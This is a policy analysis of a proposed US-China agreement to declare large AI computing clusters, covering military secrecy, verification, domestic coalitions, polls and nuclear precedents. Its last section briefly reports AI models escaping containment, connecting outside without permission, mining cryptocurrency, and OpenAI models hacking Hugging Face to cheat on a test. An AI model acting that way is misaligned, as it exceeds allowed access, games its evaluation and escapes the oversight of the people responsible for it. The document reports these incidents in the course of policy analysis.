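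The owners could publicly support the agreement and lobby over the statute that implements it, asking for a high reporting threshold, broad ranges instead of exact figures, and compensation for leaks. Chemical companies got much of what they wanted by helping to write the rules. A register that Amazon and Microsoft had helped to design would also have a better chance in Congress.

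## What would defense and intelligence agencies object to?

Even if cloud companies helped design a register, the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies could still try to stop it, because their own computers might be on it. None of them has a known public position on compute declarations, though a remark in a budget request or at a hearing may have escaped notice, and any advice to the White House would normally be secret. There is also no known public count of military AI clusters. The objections discussed here are therefore mostly inferred from how these agencies protect other secrets.

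Camp and Bachman (2025) suggest official talks with China on military uses of AI, a summit between the US and Chinese presidents, and a larger role for scientists in unofficial meetings. Their paper, *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, comes from Sandia National Laboratories, one of the Energy Department's nuclear weapons laboratories, but it is not department policy. Its summary of options does not include compute declarations. Camp and Bachman also want Sandia's Cooperative Monitoring Center to help run the unofficial talks, so some people in the nuclear weapons complex evidently think military AI is worth discussing with China.

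### The AI Action Plan's secure data centers

America's AI Action Plan, which the White House published in July 2025, recommends building high-security data centers for the military and intelligence agencies, on the expectation that agencies will use AI on some of their most sensitive data. It calls for technical standards to help these sites withstand attacks by the most capable foreign governments, and for wider use of classified computing. It also recommends agreements that would give the Defense Department priority access to commercial computing in a national emergency.

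Government computing capacity may soon be very large. In November 2025, Amazon announced plans to add nearly 1.3 gigawatts for federal customers, some of it for secret and top-secret work. That is more than the 946 megawatts at Colossus 2 and could run servers with about a million H100 chips, though Amazon would spread the capacity over several sites and much of the work would be unclassified.

### What would a chip count reveal?

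An adversary could not tell what a military cluster does from its chip count, since the same hardware can translate intercepted messages or plan air strikes. Changes in the count would reveal more. If one site grew from 5,000 chips to 50,000 between two quarterly updates, Chinese analysts would know that an important program had started and where to look for its staff and suppliers.

Reporting only a national total for military and intelligence chips would hide most of what these agencies want to protect. American agencies already accept similar arrangements for other secrets. They have published their total intelligence budget every year since 2007, although officials had argued in court that even the total would help foreign governments. The United States has also published the size of its nuclear stockpile in some years, most recently 3,748 warheads as of September 2023. It would be hard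 to argue that the total number of chips is more sensitive.

Delayed reporting would protect military chip counts for the same reason it would protect commercial ones. But it would do almost nothing to hide a data center's location, which would still be the same a year later.

### A list of targets

The United States has already given a rival the locations of its strategic weapons. Scher and colleagues point out that the 1991 START I treaty included a classified agreement with the Soviet Union to exchange coordinates and site diagrams for declared strategic arms. This precedent suggests that objections to a register of AI clusters could be answered if they concern the disclosure of coordinates alone.

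However, missiles were much better protected than data centers. Concrete silos shielded the land-based ones and submarines hid many others, so the Soviet Union could not have destroyed them all even with a perfect list. A data center is an ordinary building with vulnerable power and cooling equipment, and a few missiles or drones could put it out of action for months.

Recent attacks suggest this danger is realistic. In March 2026, during the US-Israeli war with Iran, drones struck two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates, and a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain, according to Amazon. No agreement had required anyone to declare those sites to Iran. The attacks therefore support the claim that data centers need protection in wartime, but they are not evidence that keeping their addresses secret protects them.

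Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, agree with Scher and colleagues that sites above roughly 10,000 H100s are hard to hide, mainly because satellites can spot their cooling equipment. A declaration would therefore add few large American sites to China's list of targets but many small ones, which might include the most secret. This is another reason to require declarations only above a high threshold.

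The MIRI draft makes the targeting objection harder to answer, because Scher and colleagues think the prospect of a rival disabling chip facilities would deter cheating. Their draft would move chips into fewer, declared facilities, partly because those are easier to watch and disable. It also allows equipment for switching chips off remotely if inspectors cannot verify compliance. A simple register would need neither measure, and a general would probably object to the remote switch more than to anything on the register, although the two governments would have to agree before anyone used it.

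### Classified work in commercial buildings

Since 2022, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle have shared a Pentagon cloud contract that covers work at every classification level. A register that listed each cluster's tenants would expose some of that work, so negotiators would have to leave tenants out and settle the harder problem of how to treat the buildings.

If the United States left every site that handled classified work off the register, the omissions could reveal those sites. Chinese analysts who saw a large data center in satellite photographs but not on the register would reasonably conclude that the government had something to hide there. Listing such a building like any other commercial site, with a rounded chip count and no description of its customers, would probably conceal its role better than leaving it out.

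Inspections would be more difficult. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes keeping AI data centers away from sensitive military facilities, since physical inspections and compute tracking could otherwise leak secrets. But in July 2025, Trump ordered the Pentagon to look for data center sites on military land, and the Air Force later offered companies land at several bases. An inspector counting chips in a private building on an air base would have to cross the base to get there. Managed access, such as covered windows and a fixed route, could solve part of this problem, but it would be easier to put the commercial data center somewhere else.

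### Could China hide its clusters?

China could leave chips off its list. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI, which estimates that the world has 20.2 million advanced AI chips and has traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, Epoch attributes 1.12 million to China and the rest to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Epoch has traced only 15% of all the chips to specific facilities, although it looked just for large sites and a government could find more.

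If China left a tenth of those 1.12 million chips off its register, more than 100,000 would be missing, and the estimates are probably too rough for anyone to notice from the total alone. Smaller omissions could matter too. On Scher and colleagues' assumptions, 10,000 H100s could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about four months. Biden's 2023 order required developers to report models trained at that scale. A site with 10,000 chips is also close to the smallest that satellites reliably find.

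Other methods would help inspectors find undeclared clusters. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests checking the records of data center equipment suppliers and looking for hidden rooms in building designs. It also recommends protecting whistleblowers and tracking chips from one owner to the next, which could work even if a government spread a project over many small clusters. Inspectors would still struggle to find underwater sites and other well-hidden ones. Cheating would probably be harder for the United States than for China, because American companies, journalists and courts make so much public.

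China can already hide clusters without signing anything. A register would at least give American intelligence agencies a formal statement to check. American commanders have valued this kind of information before. During the 2010 debate over New START, General Kevin Chilton, who commanded US nuclear forces, told senators that without the treaty the United States would quickly lose insight into Russian forces.

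The objection is much stronger if the agreement also limits training. The United States would then hold back its own laboratories while an undeclared Chinese cluster kept working. If the agreement only created a register, American laboratories could carry on as before, and the main danger would be officials relying too much on a false list.

Intelligence agencies might also worry that enforcing the agreement would expose their informants. If they knew of a hidden cluster only through an informant, accusing China could reveal who that person was. US negotiators might therefore never raise some known violations, which would make the agreement look more successful than it was.

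### The trouble with exempting the military

The simplest way to satisfy the Pentagon would be to exempt military and intelligence clusters on both sides, which would also ease the legal problem with the 1961 arms control statute. But a government could then hide a large project without making a false declaration, by moving the chips to a defense ministry building or having the armed forces sign a contract with the company that ran them.

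Unlike the exclusion for American nuclear sites, this exemption would cover exactly what the other government was looking for. The Amazon expansion shows that a broad exemption could remove more computing power from the American list than the largest known AI data center contains.

Negotiators have several options between a full entry and a full exemption.

| Rule for military clusters | What the other government learns | What a government could conceal without cheating |
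|---|---|---|
| Full entry | The place, size and equipment of each site | The purpose of each site |
| National total | The overall scale of military computing | How many chips any one project has |
| Exemption up to a cap | The most that the register could be missing | A project smaller than the cap |
| Full exemption | Nothing | A project of any size |

It is hard to find a compromise cap, because one low enough to rule out an important secret project would be too low for the Pentagon. An allowance of 50,000 H100s might seem too small to an agency that expects to have many more, yet at the same efficiency as before, those chips could complete a run of 10^26 operations in a little over three weeks.

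A national total looks better if there is some way to check it. Scher and colleagues mention the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which let inspectors at a former missile factory weigh and sometimes scan vehicles leaving the site but not enter the factory. Inspectors outside a data center could measure its power use, heat and network traffic. Scher and colleagues think this would give only some clues about what the chips were doing, but it might be enough to show that a declared total was far too low. The host would also have to disclose the building's location, so the agencies would give up some of the secrecy that a total was meant to preserve.

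Some researchers reject the idea that military systems should get easier treatment. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) calls for several countries to monitor the compute that goes into military AI. Its case rests partly on the untested hypothesis that computing power is more closely related to specific risks in military uses than in AI generally. This would do little to reassure an agency worried about secrets. But the paper is right that it would be odd for an agreement meant to reduce the danger of war to cover chatbots but not weapons.

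An exemption might still be tolerable at first. Scher and colleagues believe that large secret government AI facilities probably do not exist yet, and companies do most of the advanced training. If so, a first register that covered only companies would miss little. It would become less useful as governments built more of their own clusters, and the exemption would give them a reason to build more. If the Pentagon insists on an exemption, the agreement should at least make it expire after two or three years unless both sides renew it.

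### What Trump and Xi agreed about military AI

Presidents Trump and Xi have recently shown that they can discuss military AI. After they met in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that he counted this among the trip's main achievements and said competition over AI would not affect it.

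The Chinese account is less specific. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says that the two countries should coordinate on AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, but the report does not mention military decisions or an agreement about them. In September, by contrast, both governments announced the AI dialogue and incident channel in nearly identical words, as *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) shows. China may well accept Bessent's version, but the public evidence for it is one American official's interview.

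The 2026 understanding had a precedent in November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, called this a good place to start and said that neither country had been about to hand that decision to AI, according to The Star's *Biden, Xi agree they won’t give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024). The 2026 understanding goes further because it covers much more than nuclear weapons.

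The agreement is easy to overinterpret. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how it will work. Bessent did not define a "major" operation or say how involved a human would have to be. An officer who spends ten seconds approving an AI system's list of targets is involved in some sense. Neither government has offered the other any way to check compliance, and a register of computing clusters would not provide one, because a chip count can't show who approved a strike.

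The understanding suggests that military AI is not too sensitive for the two governments to discuss. So far they have accepted a promise about how their armed forces will behave, which does not require either of them to reveal any sites. A register would require them to disclose what they own, but not to promise anything about how they will use it. The Pentagon could easily support the promise and still oppose the register.

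## Which American coalitions could support declarations?

The armed forces and most cloud companies would likely resist sending a register of clusters abroad, so support for it would have to come from people who worry about AI for other reasons. American politics has many such people, on the left and the right, but none of the groups below appears to have asked for compute declarations. Their likely positions depend on what they want, whether a register would help them get it, and whether they would accept an international body. Most could probably support a law requiring owners to report large clusters to the US government, but far fewer would agree to share the list with China.

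### Progressives who want a ban

The most ambitious AI bill in Congress comes from Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus. Sanders's office announced it on September 3, 2026 (*Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*), and lawmakers unveiled it on September 23 (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*).

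Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* summarizes a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence, which they define broadly enough to include systems that only match human abilities across a wide range of tasks. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency had rules and a review process in place. People who tried to get around the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years. The United States would seek international agreements, work with allies and use export controls to stop anyone from building superintelligence.

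The summary does not mention clusters. But a worldwide ban, like a verified pause, would depend on knowing where they are, so a register would serve progressives' aims better than anyone else's. Progressives would probably also accept an international body, although Sanders and Casar do not propose one. They might also insist on a binding duty. Sanders's office complains that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic all promised to stop or pause if their technology became too dangerous, but that none has taken meaningful steps to do so. People who distrust companies' promises are unlikely to be satisfied with a political commitment between governments.

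Progressives could still be difficult allies, because some might see a register without limits on training as a substitute for the ban they want. Congress can declare a policy of seeking agreements, but it cannot make Trump negotiate one.

### House Democrats who want talks

A more cautious group wants regular talks with Beijing. On September 18, Gregory Meeks, Ami Bera, Sara Jacobs and 26 other House Democrats wrote to Secretary of State Marco Rubio and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. *Meeks, Bera, Jacobs Lead 26 Democrats in Urging AI Diplomacy with China* (House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats, 2026) lists four aims: shared safety standards and red lines, a crisis channel, action against the spread of advanced AI to third parties, and contact between American and Chinese researchers. A week later, the two governments announced their dialogue and incident channel, so Trump has given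 these Democrats part of what they asked for.

The signers want talks to reduce "risks of miscalculation". An exchange of chip counts could help, because a government that overestimates its rival's computing power may rush its own projects, though a register is not among the four aims. Jacobs and another signer, Don Beyer, also back the SAFE AI Act, so at least two of the 29 support both stronger oversight of computing at home and talks with China.

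The release describes a dialogue between two governments and does not mention an international body. Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat who signed the letter, had already circulated a broader one urging Trump to lead an international effort to establish "a global framework" for AI, according to *House Democrat pushes global effort on AI rules* (Gold, 2026).

Many House Democrats who favor diplomacy also want strict limits on chip sales to China. In January, Meeks and Gabe Amo, another signer of the September letter, challenged the administration's decision to approve sales of advanced AI chips to China (*Amo, Meeks Challenge Trump, Secretary Lutnick Plan to Sell Advanced AI Chips*, Rep. Gabe Amo's office, 2026). Jill Tokuda of Hawaii led House Democrats in a letter asking Trump to halt any chip concessions before his September talks with Xi (*Tokuda urges President Trump to protect America's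 AI advantage*, Maui Now, 2026). An agreement that gave China more chips in return for its register would probably lose these members' support.

A few Republicans also favor coordination. Tom Suozzi, a New York Democrat, and Brian Fitzpatrick, a Pennsylvania Republican, lead the House's bipartisan Problem Solvers Caucus. In a September 24 letter to Trump, they and the caucus's AI working group called for stronger US-China coordination on safety, including testing and incident reporting, and for clear consequences for AI-enabled cyber activity against American infrastructure (Problem Solvers Caucus, 2026). This is the best evidence that members of both parties support dealing with China directly, though reporting incidents is a much smaller step than listing sites. No Republicans were among the 17 senators who asked Trump for a verified agreement that week.

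### Conservatives who distrust AI companies

Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser popular with the populist right, is a surprising ally for Sanders. On September 15, both men spoke in Washington at an event organized by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safety. Curi (2026), in *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit*, reports that both wanted tougher rules and thought technology companies had too much power. But they disagreed about China. Sanders asked Trump to negotiate a treaty with Xi to pause advanced AI, while Bannon wanted to "quarantine every aspect" of AI from the Chinese Communist Party, starting before any domestic regulation.

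Bannon also demanded "no black marketed chips", and a register of Chinese clusters might help expose smuggling. But a quarantine is meant to prevent things like giving Beijing a list of American clusters. He would almost certainly reject an international body too. He may well support reporting to Washington, since he wants more control over the companies. It is unclear how many Republicans in Congress would follow him.

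John Kennedy, a Republican senator from Louisiana, has a narrower aim. His AI Emergency Button Act would require any advanced AI model sold in the United States to have a kill switch controlled by the developer, not the government. On September 16 he asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block. Rand Paul of Kentucky blocked it, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyzes prescriptions. He proposed a bipartisan committee to study superintelligence, which Kennedy rejected as a further delay.

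Because one objection was enough, the episode is weak evidence of how many Republicans agree with Kennedy. A register would do little for him directly, since his switch applies to models and a register counts chips. He also left the switch with companies, which suggests that he would dislike giving power to an international body. He might accept a reporting law that covered only a dozen or so very large owners. Such a law would also answer Paul's objection, because it would exempt doctors' offices, which have far fewer than 100,000 AI chips.

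### Neighbors, unions and churches

Local opponents of data centers have had the most success at the polls. In November, voters approved bans or restrictions in at least 38 jurisdictions, according to Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026), which summarizes an article by the technology journalist Casey Newton. Gina Hinojosa won the Texas governorship after campaigning for an immediate moratorium on new data centers. According to Hashim's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), Goldman Sachs warned investors that short-term moratoria could affect about 45% of planned growth in American capacity.

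These voters seem to care mainly about power use and electricity bills, and a confidential list given to Beijing would affect neither. They would gain more from a public American register of each site's power use. Most would have little reason to care whether an international body existed.

Local campaigns could still affect a register indirectly. Permit disputes make the size and location of planned sites public, which leaves their owners with less to hide. Bans could also push clusters elsewhere. Newton warns that AI companies can move data centers to other states or countries, "or even into space". An exchange of declarations between the United States and China would not cover a cluster that moved to a third country, and a definition based on territory might not cover computers in orbit.

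There is much less evidence about organized labor. The Teamsters, who represent truck drivers, have campaigned for laws requiring a human in self-driving trucks, while construction unions have supported data centers because their members build them. Neither has an obvious reason to care about chip counts. Unions would not be deterred by the involvement of international bodies, since unions have long taken part in the International Labour Organization, a UN agency, but they would probably use their influence on jobs instead.

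Religious groups have a somewhat more direct connection to declarations. In December 2023, Pope Francis called for a binding international treaty on AI, which gives American Catholics who agree with him a reason to accept both a binding duty and an international body. But he was concerned with peace and human dignity, and did not ask governments to report their hardware. Southern Baptists passed a resolution that year urging leaders to develop and regulate AI with great care, but it is too general to indicate a view on declarations. Nobody seems to have asked churches to support an agreement, though their support could make one respectable to conservative voters.

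### Hawks who might want China's list

Security hawks want to stay ahead of China, and they could learn more than any other group from a register of Chinese clusters. In *U.S. In 'Indefinite' AI Race With China, Congressmen Say* (Sen. Jim Banks's office, 2026), Brian Mast, the Florida Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee until January, calls advanced chips the "keystone" of the American position. Someone who believes this should want to know how many chips China has.

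Washington often has to judge Chinese progress from finished models. A Commerce Department analysis put DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese model, about eight months behind the best American ones, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*. Such comparisons are useful, but a chip count would reveal more about what a Chinese company could build next.

Some hawks also want AI policy to do more than beat China. In a letter quoted by Axios, Jim Banks, the Indiana Republican behind the AI OVERWATCH Act, calls AI a "particularly difficult domain" because of a "dual mandate", half of which is beating China. But neither Banks nor Mast appears to have proposed exchanging information with Beijing. They would probably refuse to join an international body and might, at most, consider exchanging lists of clusters directly with China if the United States had its own ways to check China's list.

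### What the polls asked

Most Americans are worried about AI, but the main polls did not cover declarations. In a national AP-NORC Center survey of 2,140 adults from September 24 to 28, 64% said AI was developing "too fast" in the United States, 27% said "about right" and 8% said "too slow" (Labow 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). The margin of error was 2.9 percentage points. Among Democrats, 76% said "too fast", compared with 54% of Republicans.

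*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten respondents thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Slightly under half said the same about competing with China. Supporters of a register could usefully cite this gap, since competition with China is the main argument against a register. But respondents could call every goal important, so their answers do not show which one they would give up.

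A mid-September Politico poll came closer to making respondents choose between reducing AI risk and staying ahead. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports that 63% saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. But respondents were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind to reduce that risk. Many, especially Trump voters, also prioritized staying ahead of other countries.

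Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (September 30, 2026) found that 73% of respondents were concerned that AI could threaten human survival and 86% favored independent safety standards for AI companies. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, which is closer to Dario Amodei's position than to Sanders's.

As far as is known, none of these polls asked about a treaty with China or a register of clusters, though others may have. Someone can think that AI is moving too fast and still not want Beijing to have a list of American data centers. But the Politico question may understate support for a register, because a register alone doesn't slow anything. A fair question would describe both sides of the exchange: "Should the United States give China a confidential list of its largest AI data centers if China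 provides the same?" Support would probably fall sharply if the pollster left out China's side.

Politicians also have only a weak reason to act on public worry about AI. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither to do a good job. Hashim thinks AI did not decide most people's votes in November, except in certain local races and ballot measures.

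### Did AI money lose the election?

Super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates, put a lot of AI industry money into the midterms. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, counts $250 million from the cryptocurrency and AI industries combined. Crypto groups spent $170 million of this, which leaves about $80 million for AI.

Both opponents and supporters of AI regulation spent money in the primaries. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarizes an investigation by the Intercept, reports that Leading the Future and Public First together spent $50.7 million. Leading the Future's donors include people linked to OpenAI, while Public First supports safety rules. The two groups spent $21.3 million of the total supporting or opposing one candidate, Alex Bores, who had written an AI bill in New York's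 legislature. Bores lost, but he thought the spending had drawn attention to AI.

The industry was more careful in the general election. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes AI super PACs changing tactics as they faced a backlash from both parties. By October 26, Leading the Future had spent only $7.4 million on general election races and still had $34 million in cash. According to Hashim, the only competitive race it entered was for the Senate in South Carolina, where the side it backed lost. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) quotes Public First calling the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts".

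Public First had an obvious interest in claiming that AI money backfired, and Democrats won nearly everywhere that night, so the losses do not prove the claim. They probably make members of Congress less afraid of that money, which could help pass a domestic reporting law. We can infer very little from them about a deal with China, which does not seem to have been a major subject of the spending.

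The effect may also fade. Haven (2026), in *Democrats Have A Mandate. They Can't Repeat Congress's Tech Governance Failures*, expects the industry to use its money to win Democrats back, and points out that both parties have a history of giving in. The industry could start with the cash that Leading the Future kept in reserve.

### What the House can do

PBS News' *Democrats clinch a historic House majority of at least 258 seats* (2026) describes the new majority as the largest since 1992. A bill needs 218 votes to pass the House if every member is present, so with 259 seats Democrats could pass a reporting law there without any Republican votes and with 41 of their own members opposed.

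Trump could veto a bill requiring declarations. Overriding him would take 290 votes in the House, including 31 Republicans, and two-thirds of the Senate. AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026), a Reuters story, mentions another method, putting AI rules into the routine bills Congress must pass each year. A short clause requiring cluster declarations would fit into the annual defense bill much more easily than a new regulator would. Hashim thinks Trump might even sign a strong AI bill, because the election could make him doubt the advisers who told him to oppose regulation.

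The House could also collect some of the data without a new law. In October, senior Democrats on several House committees asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and SpaceX about their security practices and about AI tools that had acted in unintended ways. From January, they can compel answers, because control of the committees brings subpoena power (Bracy, *Democratic midterm wins set stage for tougher tech and AI scrutiny*). A committee could ask the same companies how many chips they have and where. But the answers would cover only one point in time, and the House cannot file a declaration with another country.

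### The coalition and its breaking point

The table shows what each group would probably demand for its support. All of it is inference.

| Group | What would attract it | What would drive it away |
|---|---|---|
| Progressives | A binding duty that could lead to limits | A register that replaced limits |
| House Democrats who want talks | A direct exchange with China | More chips for China |
| Moderates in both parties | A small, practical agreement | A powerful international body |
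| Security hawks | Chinese data that they could check | Limits on American training |
| Populist conservatives | More control over AI companies | An American list in Beijing |
| Republicans like Kennedy | A narrow law for a few companies | Broad new federal powers |

The most plausible coalition for a binding declaration would join the first three groups with a few hawks. The agreement would cover only clusters above about 100,000 H100-equivalents, each government would send its list directly to the other, and American law would impose strict chip controls alongside it. Progressives would have to accept this as a first step. The combination may be more feasible than the public debate suggests, since the Sanders-Casar bill also calls for export controls and Meeks and Amo want both talks and fewer chip sales. Support from safety-minded AI companies and their employees would help but would not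 make up for the missing Republican votes.

A much broader coalition could support reporting computing clusters to Washington alone, but it would split over sending the American list to Beijing. Sanders wants a treaty with China, while Bannon wants to cut China off, so they can cooperate only as long as the subject is American companies.

Supporters of declarations might therefore want to pass the domestic law first and argue about China later. The serious risk is that populists and hawks could demand a clause barring officials from giving the data to any foreign government, and Democrats might accept it to pass the bill. The United States would then have the list it needed for a declaration, but the new law would forbid sharing it. Supporters would do better to leave foreign sharing out of the bill than to accept such a ban, even though officials would still need Congress's permission later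 to share the data.

Adding limits on training would break up the smaller coalition too. Progressives would welcome them, but the hawks would leave, and some of the moderates might as well.

### Who would fight it?

The opposing coalition starts with Trump. The headline of Oliphant (2026) sums up his position in September: *As Washington freaks out over AI, Trump declares full speed ahead*. His opposition is enough to prevent an agreement while he is president.

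Republicans who want faster AI development would support him in Congress. In June, Brett Guthrie of Kentucky, John Joyce of Pennsylvania and Bob Latta of Ohio asked for a briefing on foreign influence campaigns they believe aim to slow American AI and block its infrastructure, according to The Washington Times (2026). The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models* reports that two senior House Republicans have also urged Trump to back cheaper American models against Chinese competition. Members who already suspect foreign influence behind data center protests could easily attack an agreement that Beijing had signed.

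Industry donors would probably oppose declarations too. Super PACs like Leading the Future have mainly aimed to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers who push them (Stan, 2026, *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*). They have no known position on declarations, but donors who dislike state safety rules are unlikely to welcome a federal reporting duty that could lead to limits, especially if China would receive the reports.

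The opposition would also include hawks who care more about secrecy than about seeing China's clusters, Bannon's followers, skeptics of regulation such as Paul, and some Democrats. Tokuda's letter was about chips, but the same desire to protect the American advantage could lead a member of Congress to oppose a register. Cloud companies and defense agencies could work against the agreement in private, where they would have more influence than any of the politicians.

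Members of this coalition disagree about chip exports and AI regulation. Mast wants to stop China from getting American AI chips, whereas Trump has approved some sales and Nvidia wants to sell more. In April 2025 the administration blocked exports of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for China, then reversed the decision in July. Bannon wants tougher rules for companies whose investors fund Leading the Future. They can still stop a register without settling these disagreements, because they only have to agree that China should not get the American list.

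Opponents also need fewer people, because they have to win at only one of the steps between negotiation and filing. Their message, "They want to give China a map of our AI," is simpler than an explanation of what the United States would receive in exchange.

The main weakness of those who oppose declarations is that Trump's handling of AI is unpopular. In the AP-NORC poll, 67% disapproved of it and 31% approved. Opponents who defended his whole record on AI would be taking the unpopular side. It would be safer for them to support strict rules at home and object only to Beijing's involvement, which is roughly what Bannon already does.

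## Which events could change the American position?

Trump can block a binding compute declaration by himself until January 2029, so its supporters often hope that a "warning shot" will change minds in Washington. They mean an AI accident that frightens governments without doing irreversible damage. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026), a blog post for general readers, sketches a slowdown that begins after one. But many observers called an incident in July 2026 a warning shot, and by December the United States had not agreed to declare any clusters.

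### From the Hugging Face attack to the September summit

- March and April: Developers affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba found one of their models trying to mine cryptocurrency after it had connected to an outside server without permission, according to ChinaTechNews' *When the sandbox isn’t safe* (2026). Anthropic learned that its Mythos model had got online when a researcher received an email from it.
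- July 16 to 21: Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, reported that AI agents had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI disclosed that the agents were its own models, which had escaped a closed test and were looking for material that would help them cheat on it (Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, gives the fullest account).
- July 23: The White House was monitoring the incident, according to Revell (2026), in *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face*.
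- September 12 to 15: The heads of the leading American laboratories endorsed a slower pace. China's foreign ministry called such appeals "fearmongering".
- September 22: Hyams (2026), in *The real AI threat isn’t China, it’s accelerationism*, linked to a news report that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.
- September 25: The Washington summit ended. Trade Representative Jamieson Greer had said there were "no specific new AI developments", according to Mills (2026), in *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*, but the White House then announced the dialogue and incident channel.
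- September 29: Six companies signed the voluntary White House Accord.
- November 16: Three days before Trump met Xi again, Wang (2026), in *U.S. to Clamp Down On AI Chip Loophole Ahead Of Trump Meeting*, reported a new rule that lets the commerce secretary decide which chip buyers need more safeguards.

The November rule is the only government measure on this list with the force of law, and it concerns who buys chips. Nothing on the list requires the United States to disclose the location of its chips to another government.

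### Why did so little change?

One explanation is that the harm was too small. Booth calls the breach serious but says its immediate consequences were limited, and that similar behavior inside a hospital or power grid could have been much worse. California and New York require companies to report an AI incident only if it risks more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The attack on Hugging Face fell far below these thresholds, so OpenAI had no legal duty to disclose it.

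However, a shock doesn't need many victims to change policy. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 killed very few people, but it convinced both leaders that they had come close to nuclear war. Trump drew no such conclusion about AI in 2026, when he compared warnings about it to things he considers hoaxes. Some of his officials seem more worried. *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, a column on the conservative website Townhall, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent named "runaway AI" as one of two risks that required the leaders' attention.

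It may also be too early to judge, because only four and a half months separate OpenAI's disclosure from early December, and governments have rarely finished a binding agreement that quickly. But within ten weeks of the disclosure, the administration had set up a channel with China and reached an accord with companies, and it chose to do both in forms that created no duty to declare clusters.

A third, less discussed explanation is that the July incident gave nobody much reason to want a register. Booth's experts discussed remedies that apply to laboratories: mandatory incident disclosure, stronger containment and real-time monitoring. A list of clusters would not have prevented the escape, and everyone already knew that OpenAI used very large ones.

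The obstacles were therefore mostly Trump's views and the poor match between the accident and the remedy. The limited harm mattered because it made his position easy to keep.

### Cuba and Chernobyl

Two nuclear shocks did lead to binding agreements, and fairly fast. Neither agreement included anything like a register.

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had been negotiating a nuclear test ban since 1958. In August 1962, two months before the Cuban crisis, the Americans and British proposed a draft treaty banning all tests except those underground. The three governments signed a similar treaty in August 1963 after less than two weeks of final talks, and the Senate approved it in September by 80 to 19.

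The treaty left out underground tests because the two sides could not agree on inspections. The Americans wanted at least seven a year on Soviet territory, while the Soviets would accept no more than three. Each side could detect most other kinds of test from outside the testing country. The Joint Chiefs of Staff supported the treaty in return for promises that included continued underground testing and strong weapons laboratories. Fear of radioactive fallout had also been building for years, so the crisis was not the treaty's only cause.

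Governments acted even sooner after Chernobyl. The Soviet government said nothing publicly for more than two days after its reactor exploded on April 26, 1986, and by then Swedish monitors had detected the radiation. Exactly five months after the accident, governments opened two conventions for signature. One requires countries to notify others of a nuclear accident that could affect them, and the other concerns emergency help. The drafters could start from voluntary guidelines on both subjects that the International Atomic Energy Agency had issued in 1984 and 1985.

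| | Cuban missile crisis | Chernobyl |
|---|---|---|
| Delay before signature | About nine months | Five months |
| Preparation | Talks since 1958, and a draft from before the crisis | Voluntary guidelines from 1984 and 1985 |
| American approval | Senate vote of 80 to 19, about 11 months after the crisis | Ratification in September 1988, almost two and a half years after the accident |
| What governments had to report | Nothing | Accidents, when they happen |

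If an agreement on declaring compute followed OpenAI's disclosure as quickly as the nuclear agreements followed Chernobyl and the Cuban missile crisis, it would come on December 21, 2026, or in late April 2027, respectively. No government is known to have a draft that could be ready by either date. MIRI's draft is detailed, but it would require far more than either nuclear agreement did.

The United States and the Soviet Union also took much longer to tell each other what weapons they had. The first treaty in force that required them to exchange detailed lists of missiles and their locations was the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, signed in 1987, 25 years after the Cuban crisis. If AI followed the same pattern, a bad accident would first lead the United States and China to turn their incident channel into a binding duty to report accidents, and they would need some further reason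 to agree to a register of computing clusters.

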